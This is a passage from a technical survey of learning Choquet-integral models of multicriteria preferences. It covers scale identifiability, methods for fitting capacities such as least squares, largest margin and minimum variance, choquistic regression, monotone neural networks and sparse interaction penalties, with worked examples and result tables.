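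| Coordinate ordering | Trade-offs between two criteria are additive in at least one direction, and the resulting comparisons of scores contain no cycle. |
| Consistency within a criterion | Which of two differences in level is larger does not depend on the differences one measures them against. |
| Consistency across criteria | Differences keep their order when one translates them into equally valuable differences on another criterion. |
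| Bi-independence | A change of level that is an improvement somewhere is an improvement wherever the criterion has any weight. |
| Essentiality | Every criterion makes a difference to some option. |
| Restricted solvability | If one level makes an option better than a given rival and another makes it worse, some level makes the two equally good. |
| Archimedean axiom | Only finitely many equal steps fit between two levels. |

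The two consistency axioms compare differences only within regions where the order of the scores does not change. These axioms and some technical assumptions together guarantee that scales and a capacity exist. One assumption is that another level always lies between any two levels of a criterion, which rules out star ratings and numbers of rooms. No finite set of answers can confirm such assumptions. This result therefore helps interpret the model, but an analyst with a list of comparisons still has to look for scales and a capacity that fit them.

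Labreuche (2012), in *An Axiomatization of the Choquet Integral and Its Utility Functions*, also does not assume commensurate scales, but Timonin notes that his conditions concern the utility functions. Labreuche (2014), in *Construction of a Bi-capacity and Its Utility Functions without any Commensurability Assumption*, extends the approach to bi-capacities, which treat good and bad scores differently. It starts with a known overall function U and separates it into scales and an aggregation rule. If the rule is a Choquet integral, the rate at which U rises with one criterion can jump when that criterion's score passes the score of another criterion with which it interacts. The jump shows where scores on the two scales are equal.

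### How far preferences determine the scales

Timonin also proves how much the scales can change while a Choquet integral still represents the same preferences. The criteria are divided into interaction groups, so that any set containing criteria from different groups has zero mass. Within a group, one can change the scales only by multiplying all scores by the same positive number and adding the same constant to them. The multiplier and constant can differ between groups, and the capacity changes to compensate.

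If all criteria belong to one group, the preferences determine the capacity completely and the scales up to a common zero and unit. An exception is a level at which a criterion has all the weight whenever it matters, as under the minimum. At such a level, the preferences determine only the order of the scores. If no criteria interact, each criterion is its own group, and the weights of an additive function are almost arbitrary, since doubling a weight and halving the corresponding scores leaves the preferences unchanged.

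The mayor's function for station sites lies between these extremes. Connection and centrality interact, but economy forms its own group. Suppose the mayor's adviser halves the economy scores, so they run from 0 to 5 instead of from 0 to 10. To keep the ranking of sites the same, the mass of economy must double relative to the others. After dividing the masses by their new total of 1.2, the importance of economy is 0.33 instead of 0.2, and the interaction between connection and centrality is −0.28 instead of −0.33, although the mayor's preferences have not changed.

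Timonin concludes that even unlimited data cannot identify the capacity if the preferences contain too little interaction. This does not affect predictions, because all equivalent versions of the model rank the options identically. But one can compare the importance of two criteria only if they belong to the same interaction group. An interaction index of zero between criteria from different groups is safer to interpret, because it stays zero under every permitted change of scale.

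Li and colleagues fitted 2-additive Choquet integrals to TripAdvisor hotel ratings to find which features mattered to different kinds of travellers. They used the stars as scores, which assumes that four stars for location are as good as four stars for price and that each additional star is worth the same. Timonin accepts that travellers may have such a common scale in mind but sees no real evidence of it. The stars might only rank hotels on each feature separately. Assuming a common scale makes the capacity unique, even without interaction, but the reported importances are then only as reliable as that assumption.

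### Learning scales and capacity together

When the scales are unknown, the conditions on the model are not linear, because they multiply unknown masses by unknown scores and because the scales determine which score is the lowest in a group.

Products of unknowns make the search harder because the average of two solutions may not be a solution. Suppose a person's answers imply that a weight times a score is at most 0.1. A weight of 0.9 with a score of 0.1 satisfies this, and so does a weight of 0.1 with a score of 0.9. But their average, with a weight and a score of 0.5 each, gives a product of 0.25. As a result, a program can reach a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

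Goujon and Labreuche (2013), in *Holistic Preference Learning with the Choquet Integral*, alternate between two linear problems, one that finds the capacity for the current scales and one that finds the scales for the current capacity. Each minimises the number of examples that the model fails to reproduce. This number need not rise, since either step can keep the previous solution. However, the procedure can stop at scales and a capacity that neither step can improve alone, even if changing both together would help.

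Angilella and colleagues search for the scales at random instead. If ten cars have ten different acceleration figures, the program draws ten random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them and assigns them to the cars in order. It does the same for every other criterion. With these scores fixed, a linear programme finds the 2-additive capacity that satisfies the buyer's comparisons by the largest margin. After many repetitions, the analyst can show the buyer the scales that gave the largest margin. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the scales, but with ten cars and five criteria it has to draw up to 50 numbers per repetition, and good combinations may be rare.

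Machine learning methods assume a particular shape for the scales. Herin describes one that builds each scale from S-shaped curves and fits the curves and the capacity together with a general nonlinear solver. This takes a lot of computation, even for 2-additive capacities. A neural network can use the same curves, but someone must first arrange the criteria in a hierarchy.

### Asking about the scales first

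An interviewer can avoid the joint problem by asking questions whose answers depend on only one scale. Interviewers commonly ask first for the neutral and satisfactory levels of each criterion, which are the reference levels that define binary options.

The interviewer can fill in the scores between them using the MACBETH method, as Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick did in 2003. The person compares options that differ on one criterion and are neutral on all others, and says whether each difference in attractiveness is, for instance, weak or strong. Above the neutral level, such an option is worth μ({i}) u_i(x_i), so differences in value are proportional to differences in score, whatever the rest of the capacity is. The method fails if the criterion has no weight by itself, like mathematics in the dean's 2-additive capacity, because all these options are equally good. Herin also considers some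 of the questions hard to answer.

Herin's own method uses only indifferences. Suppose that 900 euros and 40 square metres are the neutral levels of rent and size, and that all other criteria stay neutral. The interviewer describes a flat of 50 square metres for 1,000 euros and asks what rent would make a flat of 60 square metres equally good. If the answer is 1,100 euros, the interviewer asks the same question about a flat of 50 square metres for 1,100 euros. Suppose the answer this time is 1,180. Then

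u(1,000) − u(1,100) = u(1,100) − u(1,180),

where u is the scale for rent. Rent scores below neutral and size above neutral in all these flats, so the order of the scores and the weights stay the same. The ten extra square metres are therefore worth the same amount both times, and each rise in rent exactly cancels it. The capacity and the size scale drop out of the equation. For rents better than neutral, the interviewer uses two sizes that are no better than neutral.

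The older technique of standard sequences continues such a chain across the whole scale, so an early mistake affects every later answer. Herin instead collects many separate triples of levels, with different starting points and different reference criteria. The scale is a weighted combination of I-splines, smooth curves that never fall. A linear programme chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying all the equations. The interviewer can decide whether to ask more questions by checking for large differences among the scales that fit almost equally well.

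Herin tested the method on simulated people whose answers contained random errors. For bets on money, which need only one scale from 0 to 1, these are the averages over 1,000 simulated models:

| Triples | Distance from the true scale | Largest gap between scales that fit almost equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.354 | 0.687 |
| 16 | 0.024 | 0.124 |
| 32 | 0.004 | 0.072 |

In a test of the version for several criteria, the average distance over ten simulated models was 0.022, compared with 0.084 for standard sequences. The simulated people answered according to a Choquet integral, and their true scales were combinations of I-splines, like the learned ones, so real people may be harder to model. The method also takes many questions. Each triple requires two answers, so 16 triples take 32, and ten criteria of different kinds would take 320 before the interviewer learned anything about the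 capacity.

The triples determine only the shape of each scale. To make the scales commensurate, Herin assigns scores of −1, 0 and 1 to the worst, neutral and best levels of every criterion. If the person likes the best available rent much more than the best available size, these scores are wrong, and the error cannot be detected from any number of triples.

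## Fitting a capacity to a fixed set of ratings and comparisons

Once the scales are fixed, the analyst still has to choose a capacity. For a typical list of answers, either many capacities reproduce all of them or none does. A fitting method has to return a single capacity in both situations, and two methods can return quite different capacities from the same answers.

### What each answer contributes

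If a guest rates a hotel 7 out of 10, its utility U(x) should be close to 7, and the usual penalty is the squared difference [U(x) − 7]².

If an option is rated in an ordered category, such as "poor", "fair" or "good", its utility must lie in the interval between that category's thresholds. A hotel rated "fair", for example, must satisfy t_1 ≤ U(x) < t_2. The thresholds can be treated as unknowns, like the masses, because the conditions remain linear.

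If the person prefers x to y, then U(x) − U(y) ≥ δ, where δ is the smallest difference in value that the person considers significant. If the person is indifferent, the difference lies between −δ and δ. *A review of methods for capacity identification* (Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer, 2008) gives each kind of statement its own threshold, so "statistics matters more than English" requires a minimum difference between two Shapley importances. Timonin adds veto criteria and their opposite, "favour" criteria. Every group that contains a favour criterion has a weight of 1.

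Grabisch and colleagues note that people rarely judge more than 20 options, because judging them takes so long. A strict ranking of 20 options gives only 19 independent inequalities, while a 2-additive capacity on ten criteria has 54 free parameters.

### Four methods and seven students

Grabisch and colleagues compare the classical methods on an invented institute that trains econometricians. Seven students have marks in statistics, probability, economics, management and English. Every mark is either 18 or 11:

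| Student | Subjects with 18 |
|---|---|
| a | Statistics, English |
| b | Statistics, economics |
| c | Economics, English |
| d | Statistics, probability |
| e | Economics, management |
| f | Economics |
| g | English |

The institute ranks the students from a to g and regards half a mark as a significant difference. No weighted sum can reproduce this ranking, because a ranks above b only if English has more weight than economics, and f ranks above g only if English has less.

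When the marks are used as scores, each student's value is 11 plus 7 times the weight of the group of subjects in which the student got 18. The ranking therefore involves only 7 of the 30 unknown weights, and the rest have to be determined by the choice of method.

**Least squares** is the oldest method. It minimises

Σ_x [U(x) − y(x)]²,

where y(x) is the rating of option x, subject to monotonicity. It needs ratings, so suppose the institute gives the students 15, 14.5, 14, 13.5, 13, 12.5 and 12. A 2-additive capacity can match all seven exactly, but it has 14 free numbers, and seven equations leave half of that freedom unused. Which of the perfect solutions comes out depends on the solver.

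Grabisch's HLMS (Heuristic Least Mean Squares) algorithm starts from a default capacity, usually the one that gives the plain average. Each example changes only the weights that enter that option's value, and after every pass the algorithm moves the untouched weights towards the average of their neighbours. It also matches the seven ratings and gives the criteria more even importances, but it cannot keep the capacity 2-additive.

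Marichal and Roubens **maximise the smallest margin** between preferred and less preferred options, using only comparisons. They take the linear programme that tests whether the comparisons are representable, require U(x) − U(y) ≥ δ + ε for every stated preference of x over y, and maximise ε. Several capacities may reach the maximum.

**Minimum variance**, from Kojadinovic, looks for the most even capacity that satisfies the comparisons. It minimises

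(1/n) Σ_i Σ_{A⊆N\{i}} [|A|! (n−|A|−1)!/n!] × [μ(A ∪ {i}) − μ(A) − 1/n]².

The last bracket is the difference between what criterion i adds to group A and 1/n, the amount it would add if all criteria were equally important and none interacted. The factor with the factorials is the same as in the Shapley importance. Minimising this variance is equivalent to maximising a form of entropy.

**Minimum distance** starts from a default capacity chosen by the analyst and finds the nearest capacity that satisfies the comparisons. One measure of distance is the average squared difference between the values the two capacities give an option, over all combinations of scores between 0 and 1. This objective and the variance are strictly convex, so if any capacity satisfies the comparisons, each method has exactly one solution.

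With 2-additive capacities, and the plain average as the default for minimum distance, the results are:

| | Least squares | Largest margin | Minimum variance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a | 15.00 | 18.00 | 15.25 | 14.95 |
| Value of g | 12.00 | 14.18 | 12.25 | 11.95 |
| Importance of statistics | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Importance of probability | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
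| Importance of economics | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Importance of management | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Importance of English | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

All four capacities reproduce the ranking, but the one with the largest margin is extreme. Under it, student a has an overall score of 18, so statistics and English together have the full weight of 1. A student with 18 in those two subjects and 0 in the other three would also score 18 overall. The same student would score about 11 under the minimum-variance capacity and about 10 under the minimum-distance capacity. The institute has given no information that supports any of these scores.

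Grabisch and colleagues expect the analyst to show such results to the decision maker and ask for more information. In this example, the institute objects that statistics and probability should be equally important, and so should economics and management. Adding these statements brings the importances from the three methods close together, but the interactions still differ. The interaction index for statistics and English is −0.03 under the largest-margin method and 0.10 under the other two. The subjects are therefore slight substitutes under the first method and complements under the others, although all three capacities are consistent with everything the institute has said so far.

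When there are few answers, minimum variance or minimum distance seems the safer choice. Both depart from an even weighting only as far as needed to fit the answers, so any interaction in the fitted capacity has at least some basis in the answers. They may well understate the interaction, though, because favoring an even weighting is also an assumption about the person.

### When no capacity fits

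The institute next requires subjects of the same kind to be substitutes and all other pairs to be complements, with each interaction at least 0.05 in absolute value. No 2-additive capacity can satisfy this requirement together with the ranking and the gaps of half a mark. A 3-additive capacity can, but the institute may prefer a simpler model that fits approximately.

Meyer and Roubens developed a generalised form of least squares for this purpose. It treats the targets y(x) as unknowns, applies the margins to them instead of to U, and minimises Σ[U(x) − y(x)]² over the capacity and the targets together. For the seven students it gives values of 13.67, 13.44, 12.81, 12.57, 11.81, 11.57 and 11.21. The order is right, but four of the six gaps are smaller than half a mark, and the smallest is 0.23. The size of the required gaps therefore ruled out an exact 2-additive solution, which would have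 existed if the institute had asked for gaps of 0.2.

No capacity can reconcile the marks of students E to H with the dean's preferences, so the same method would, as a compromise, give the two students in each pair the same score. The method is less useful when the answers can be fitted exactly. The sum of squares is then zero for every capacity that fits, and Grabisch and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict which one the solver will return.

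Another remedy is to change the data. The survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) describes methods that relabel options until none has a worse label than an option it equals or beats on every criterion. This removes conflicts that no increasing function could represent. It would not change the dean's preferences, because none of the students E to H equals or beats another in every subject.

One can also treat answers as partly random. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) adds a random error to each option's Choquet value, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. A preference for the worse option is then unlikely but possible. With a logistic curve in place of normally distributed errors, the probability of preferring x to y is

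1/(1 + exp(−γ[U(x) − U(y)])),

where a larger γ means less noise. Suppose the dean prefers F to E on three occasions and G to H once. Whatever the capacity, F's lead over E equals H's lead over G, so the most likely fit gives F a 75% chance against E and G a 25% chance against H. The model treats the dean's fourth answer as a probable slip, although it follows from the same rule as the other three. Noise in such a model therefore includes any regularity that the Choquet integral cannot represent.

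### Choquistic regression

Many data sets record only a yes or a no, for example whether an employer would accept an applicant. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning monotone nonlinear models using the Choquet integral*, model such answers by putting a Choquet integral in place of the weighted sum in logistic regression:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ[U(x) − β])).

The threshold β is the value at which yes and no are equally likely, and γ again measures precision. In one of their data sets, where a decision maker accepts or rejects job applicants, the average fitted γ is 8.07, so an applicant whose value is 0.1 above the threshold has a 69% chance of acceptance. In another, where psychologists judge applicants' suitability, γ is 45.12 and the same margin gives a 99% chance of a yes.

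The method maximises the log-likelihood

Σ_j [y_j log p_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j)],

where y_j is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and p_j is the predicted probability of a yes. The masses must add up to 1 and satisfy the usual monotonicity conditions, and a penalty on their absolute values discourages unnecessary interactions. Without the penalty, taking the products γm(A) and γβ as the unknowns makes the problem concave, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local solution.

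If some capacity separates every yes from every no, the unpenalized likelihood keeps rising as γ grows. In the limit, the option closest to the threshold dominates the log-likelihood, so choquistic regression selects the capacity that keeps this option as far from the threshold as possible, as the largest-margin method does.

Fallah Tehrani and colleagues set an option's score on each criterion to the share of training options that do no better on it. This handles outliers well, but it assumes that beating 70% of the options on one criterion is as good as beating 70% on another.

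They tested the method on nine data sets with 120 to 1,728 examples and four to eight criteria. Each test used 20%, 50% or 80% of the examples for training, with 100 random splits. Cross-validation on the training examples chose k. These are the average ranks of six methods by error rate, where 1 is best:

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choquistic regression | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
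| Logistic regression | 3.78 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| Kernel logistic regression, quadratic | 4.00 | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Kernel logistic regression, Gaussian | 3.33 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Monotone rule ensemble | 4.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Logistic model trees | 3.89 | 3.67 | 3.44 |

The kernel methods can also represent interactions, but *A Reliable Version of Choquistic Regression* points out that they are not necessarily monotone. Two methods' ranks must differ by at least 2.28 for the difference to be significant at the 10% level. Choquistic regression's lead over ordinary logistic regression is significant with 50% and 80% of the data, but its lead over logistic model trees never is. Its advantage is also smaller when measured by the probability that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen no case. By that measure, choquistic regression, the Gaussian kernel and logistic model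 trees tie for first place with 20% of the data.

### How the error falls with more examples

The averages hide large differences between data sets. The next table gives error rates in percent for the smallest and largest training sets, with the share of training data converted into a number of examples:

| Data | Criteria | Examples | Logistic regression | Choquistic, k by cross-validation | Choquistic, general capacity |
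|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 8 | 24 | 21.2 | 17.1 | 23.3 |
| | | 96 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 21.9 |
| Processor speed | 6 | 42 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 13.4 |
| | | 167 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Psychologists on applicants | 4 | 98 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| | | 390 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Accepting applicants | 4 | 200 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| | | 800 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Students on lecturers | 4 | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
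| | | 800 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 346 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| | | 1,382 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

For the processors, logistic regression has a lower error than choquistic regression with 42 examples, but it hardly improves with more, while the error of choquistic regression falls by three quarters. The general capacity, which has no limit on k, does worse than logistic regression when fitted to 24 houses or 42 processors.

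Fallah Tehrani and colleagues also tried to bound k before fitting. They looked for groups of criteria whose lowest scores were nearly the same in almost all training examples, since such groups don't need separate masses. This usually reduced k to 3 or 4, but predictions were generally worse than when k was chosen by cross-validation. For 24 houses, the error was 22.9%.

Few of these data sets describe preferences. The house and processor data record prices and speeds. Among the data sets of human judgements, modelling interaction between criteria helps noticeably for the evaluations of lecturers but makes almost no difference for one decision maker's choices to accept or reject applicants, even with 800 examples.

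These figures also don't show how well a recommender system would do with a handful of ratings from one user. The TripAdvisor study that Timonin criticises for using stars as scores avoided this problem by pooling travellers into groups, such as American businessmen and European families, and fitting one capacity to each group. This gives more ratings per capacity, but if members of a group disagree about an interaction, their opposing preferences may cancel out in the fitted capacity.

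### Learning to rank with a soft margin

In 2010, Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and Hüllermeier adapted the largest-margin method to larger and noisier data in *Preference Learning using the Choquet Integral*. Let D be the set of pairs (s, t) in which s should rank above t. If the data consist of ordered categories, every option in a higher category forms a pair with every option in a lower one, and thresholds are unnecessary. The method maximises

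M − (c/|D|) Σ_{(s,t)∈D} (ξ_s + ξ_t)

subject to U(s) − U(t) ≥ M − ξ_s − ξ_t for every pair, ξ_s ≥ 0 for every option, and the conditions on a capacity. M is the margin, and the slack ξ_s is the amount by which option s may fall short of it. A large c makes slack expensive. If some capacity fits every pair and c is large enough, all slack is zero and the result is the largest-margin capacity. Since the slack belongs to an option and not to a pair, a single mislabelled journal needs only one correction, however many pairs contain it.

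The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options. A thousand options in two equal categories give 250,000 pairs. A longer paper of the same title by Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and Hüllermeier handles this with cutting planes. The algorithm first solves the problem without any of the pair conditions. It then repeatedly adds the condition that the current solution violates most and solves the problem again, until no violation exceeds a small tolerance. This usually happens long before it has added every condition.

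The 2010 experiments used 172 mathematics journals in four quality categories, with five criteria such as citations per year and impact factor, and varied the number of training comparisons from 100 to 600. Across this range, the Choquet integral ranked new journals best, a quadratic kernel method came second and a linear model came last. Raising k from 1 to 2 produced most of the gain, and larger groups brought no further benefit. Beliakov and James had earlier sorted the same journals directly into their categories, penalizing each prediction by the number of categories it was off.

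The longer paper covers 15 data sets and trains on half of each. It measures the share of pairs from different categories that a method puts in the right order. Some of the results are:

| Data | Weighted sum | Cubic kernel | Choquet, k = 2 | Choquet, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.845 |
| Concrete strength | 0.865 | 0.896 | 0.915 | 0.905 |
| Car evaluation | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.941 | 0.977 |
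| Psychologists on applicants | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| Students on lecturers | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.861 |

The general Choquet integral beat the weighted sum on 13 of the 15 data sets, which Fallah Tehrani and colleagues regard as statistically significant. But seven of the 15 come from the same textile-dyeing process, and without them it won on six of eight. Both data sets on which it lost contain people's judgements of other people. For the lecturers, this is the opposite of the result for choquistic regression, although that study only separated good evaluations from bad ones, while this one ordered five categories. Whether modelling interaction improves predictions for the same students may therefore depend on the prediction task.

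*Modelling Human Decision Behaviour with Preference Learning* also learns from pairwise comparisons. It fits an "attitudinal" Choquet integral, which adds a parameter for the decision maker's general attitude, and reports more accurate predictions on 16 standard data sets.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

All these methods add monotonicity to the problem as a long list of conditions. In 2020, Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, in *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, built it into the architecture of a neural network. Each unit computes

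Σ_i a_i z_i + Σ_{i<j} [b_ij min(z_i, z_j) + c_ij max(z_i, z_j)],

with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. This is the 2-additive integral written as an average of elementary rules. Every unit is increasing in its inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1, so its output can serve as a score for the next unit. A whole hierarchy of units is therefore monotone at every step of training, whatever the data.

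*NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals* (Sebag, 2022) describes Neur-HCI, a framework that learns the scales together with the capacities. A scale may rise throughout, have a peak in the middle, as room temperature would need, or have a valley there. The same network can train on ratings, categories or pairwise preferences. An expert still has to supply the hierarchy.

Different hierarchies can compute the same function if the criteria do not interact. Suppose one unit gives two scores weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit averages the result with a third score. This is just a weighted sum with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which needs no hierarchy. When criteria do interact, the function has creases, the boundaries between its linear pieces, and these can reveal the structure. The hierarchy in the earlier example takes the higher of the third score and the average of the first two, so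 its crease lies where that average equals the third score. This location shows that the first two criteria combine before the third comes in. Labreuche characterises these creases and presents an identifiability result for hierarchical models. However, a finite list of answers may have no options near the creases, and then several hierarchies will fit it equally well.

### Choquet layers in an image classifier

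*CHOQOLATE*, from September 2026, applies these units to image recognition. A vision-language model scores how well a picture matches words such as "muzzle", "tail" and "engine". These scores are highly redundant. For example, a cat's face scores high for "tail" even if no tail is visible. One layer of Choquet integrals combines the scores into eight nodes, and a second layer turns the nodes into a value for each class.

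To keep the coefficients non-negative with a sum of 1, the classifier computes them from unrestricted parameters by a softmax, which takes the exponential of each parameter and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the parameters. For a single layer, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the parameter of term i is

(predicted probability − true label) × w_i × (f_i − U),

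where f_i is the term's value for the current image (a score, or the minimum or maximum of two scores), w_i is its coefficient, and U is the integral's output. Because of the factor w_i, a term with a tiny coefficient hardly changes any more. In training on everyday scenes, one concept, such as "train", quickly gained most of the weight in a node. Related concepts then gained some, while the weights of unrelated ones went to zero. In a classifier for cats, dogs and cars, one node ended up with ear, muzzle and torso, and another with bodywork, licence plate and engine. Nobody had told the program which concepts belong together.

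With eight nodes for every method, the accuracies in percent were:

| Data | Classes | *CHOQOLATE* | Best of four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 3 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| Architectural styles | 4 | 68.9 | 58.1 |
| Everyday scenes | 6 | 64.2 | 56.9 |
| Bird species | 200 | 34.2 | 35.8 |

Interaction contributes little to this result. On the everyday scenes, a model with pairwise terms but no softmax reached 56.9% accuracy, and adding the softmax raised this to 64.9%. Adding pairwise terms to a model that already had the softmax barely changed the accuracy or the grouping of concepts, so weighted averages trained the same way would apparently have done about as well. The pairwise terms made the nodes easier to interpret only when their coefficients were penalized.

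Someone who knows a concept is misleading can delete it after training by setting its coefficients to zero and rescaling the others. In a test with water birds and land birds, where the training pictures mostly showed each kind against its usual background, removing the background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 46.5% to 68.3%. But since no coefficient can be negative, the classifier cannot count the absence of ears directly as evidence for a car. Each node also needs n² coefficients for n concepts, or 51,076 for the 226 concepts in the bird data.

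Because small coefficients freeze, if two criteria are redundant in the data, the one that gains weight first may keep it. The learned capacity then depends on the starting values and the order of the examples as well as on the person's answers.

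## Letting the data choose which interactions to keep

A k-additive capacity limits the size of the interacting groups before anyone looks at the answers. The alternative is sparsity: groups of any size may have a mass, but the analyst looks for a capacity in which few of them do. Herin gives an example with three criteria:

U = 0.1z_1 + 0.2z_2 + 0.3z_3 + 0.4 min(z_1, z_2, z_3).

No pair has a mass, so a binary option that is satisfactory on two criteria is worth the sum of their weights. An option that is satisfactory on all three is worth 1, although the three weights add up to only 0.6. A 2-additive function that gives the right values to the single criteria and the pairs must value this option at 0.6, so it misses the interaction among the three criteria.

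The difference grows with the number of criteria. Suppose a person judges options mainly by their worst score and uses the average to break ties. With twelve criteria, this rule needs 13 masses, one for each criterion and one for the full set. A 2-additive capacity has up to 78 masses but cannot represent the rule. A k-additive capacity can represent it only if k = 12, which allows up to 4,095 masses.

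Sparsity makes sense only for masses, not for the other descriptions of a capacity. Once a single criterion has a positive weight, so does every group that contains it. Interaction indices, which exist for groups of every size, have the same problem. Herin proves that if no mass is negative and the largest group with a nonzero mass has t criteria, at least 2^t − 1 indices differ from zero. In the example with twelve criteria, all 4,095 indices do.

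### A penalty that sets masses to zero

Herin's method, developed with Patrice Perny and Nataliya Sokolovska, minimises

total loss + λ Σ_{|S|≥2} |m(S)|

over all capacities. For a preference for x over y, the loss is the amount by which U(y) exceeds U(x), if it does. For an indifference, it is the absolute difference between the two values. The number λ is the price of interaction. Single criteria are exempt from the penalty, so a very high price leads to a weighted sum.

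The penalty adds λ per unit of mass on a group, so the best mass is exactly zero if the first bit of mass would reduce the loss by less than λ per unit. A penalty on squared masses does not have this effect, because the penalty per unit approaches zero as the mass shrinks. Herin chooses λ by cross-validation, taking the largest value whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The whole problem is a linear programme, but it has more than 2^(n+1) variables for n criteria, so it is practical only up to about a dozen criteria.

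The penalty can select the wrong groups because the lowest scores of overlapping groups tend to be correlated. Among the dean's students A to D, statistics is never the worst subject, so the lower of the mathematics and language marks is also the lowest of all three. The dean's capacity gave 0.25 × statistics + 0.75 × min(mathematics, language). Replacing min(mathematics, language) with the minimum of all three marks leaves all four students' values unchanged, so we cannot tell from these students which of the two groups interacts.

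The overlap is usually only partial. If three scores are independent and uniformly distributed, the minimum of two has a correlation of 0.73 with the minimum of all three. Statisticians test whether such correlations are harmful by rescaling all terms to the same variance and predicting an irrelevant term from the relevant ones by linear regression. If the relevant terms have positive coefficients in the true model, the sum of the regression coefficients must be between -1 and 1. Otherwise the penalty may fail to separate the relevant terms from the irrelevant one, however much data there is.

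Herin applies this test to a model with masses on three single criteria and on the group of all three. The calculation assumes that the penalty also covers single criteria, and it gives a sum of 1.07 for each irrelevant pair, just above the limit. If single criteria are exempt, as in Herin's own method, only the coefficient of the three-criteria term counts, and it is 0.46, below the limit. Simulations provide better evidence for the problem.

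The remedy is an adaptive penalty. The first fit penalizes squared masses, which keeps nearly every group but roughly estimates each one's importance. The second fit penalizes absolute masses again, but divides λ for each group by the absolute value of its mass from the first fit. The penalty per unit of mass is then 30 times as large for a group whose first mass was 0.01 as for one whose first mass was 0.3.

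### How well the adaptive penalty recovers the true groups

In one simulation with eight criteria, the true capacity had a mass of 0.7 on the full set and small masses on the single criteria. The adaptive penalty recovered exactly these groups, while the standard penalty added others. The average violation of new comparisons was 0.039 with the adaptive penalty and 0.535 with a 2-additive capacity.

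A broader test used 20 random capacities on eight criteria, each with about ten nonzero masses, and 250 noisy comparisons per capacity. The error is again the size of the violations and not their number:

| Method | Test error | Masses kept | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive penalty | 0.07 | 16.1 | 74% |
| Standard penalty | 0.07 | 25.1 | 82% |
| No penalty | 0.09 | 206.7 | 97% |
| 2-additive | 0.37 | 21.9 | 95% |
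| 4-additive | 0.13 | 148.2 | 98% |
| k by cross-validation | 0.09 | 147.0 | 97% |

The adaptive penalty predicts as well as any other method and produces the shortest formula. But about three quarters of the masses it keeps are absent from the true capacity. Some of these may belong to single criteria, which the penalty doesn't apply to. It leaves out about 239 groups, and on average only 1% of them have a true mass, so it could miss two or three of the ten groups that have one. A short formula that predicts well can therefore be mostly wrong about which criteria interact, even when the true capacity is sparse and there are 250 comparisons.

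Noise also affects which interactions are selected. In a test with five criteria, Herin repeated the fit on ten data sets. Without noise, the fit found the true masses every time. With random errors of up to 0.1 in each option's value, false interactions appeared, including one among all five criteria, and the sizes of the masses varied widely.

On four real data sets, the adaptive penalty kept very few masses:

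| Data | Criteria | Adaptive penalty | 2-additive | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists on applicants | 4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 12.7 |
| Quality of life in cities | 5 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 23.3 |
| Processor speed | 6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 42.0 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 7 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 55.8 |

Herin found no significant differences in test error between the methods. The results support the conclusion that these data can be predicted with hardly any interaction. Herin also suggests that the adaptive penalty identifies the few groups that matter, but the results don't establish this, because nobody knows the true groups and models with many more masses predict about equally well.

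### Fitting more than twenty criteria

To handle more criteria, Herin replaces the linear programme with a series of easier problems. This method, iteratively reweighted least squares, uses the fact that |m| is the smallest value of (m²/z + z)/2 over all positive z, which it reaches at z = |m|. Each round therefore uses the penalty

(λ/2) Σ_S m(S)² / |previous m(S)|,

with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. If a mass was 0.5 in the previous round, its square is divided by 0.5, and if it was 0.01, by 0.01. Small masses become more and more expensive until they vanish.

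Each round still has 2^n − 1 unknown masses, but the squared penalty allows a dual formulation with one unknown per comparison and one more for the condition that the masses add up to 1. With 500 comparisons on 22 criteria, that means 501 unknowns instead of 4,194,303. The masses follow from the solution:

m(S) = (|previous m(S)|/λ) × [c + Σ_j a_j (min_{i∈S} x_i^j − min_{i∈S} y_i^j)],

where x^j and y^j are the scores of the two options in comparison j, and a_j and c are the dual unknowns. A preference that the model reproduces by more than the required margin has a_j = 0 and so no influence on the masses.

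The first round gives all groups the same penalty, so a formula for the Choquet integral can provide the sums over groups that the dual problem needs. This takes about n² steps per pair of options and avoids listing the groups. After this round, the algorithm computes all the masses once and discards those below a threshold, which was 0.00001 in the tests. This step still takes time and memory proportional to 2^n, and too high a threshold could remove a group that matters.

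In simulations with 250 preferences and 250 indifferences, the method fitted 22 criteria in under 450 seconds. The linear programme gave no solution beyond 17 criteria, and up to that point the two methods predicted about equally well. Herin also compared the method with k-additive models, this time by the share of preferences that each predicted in the wrong direction:

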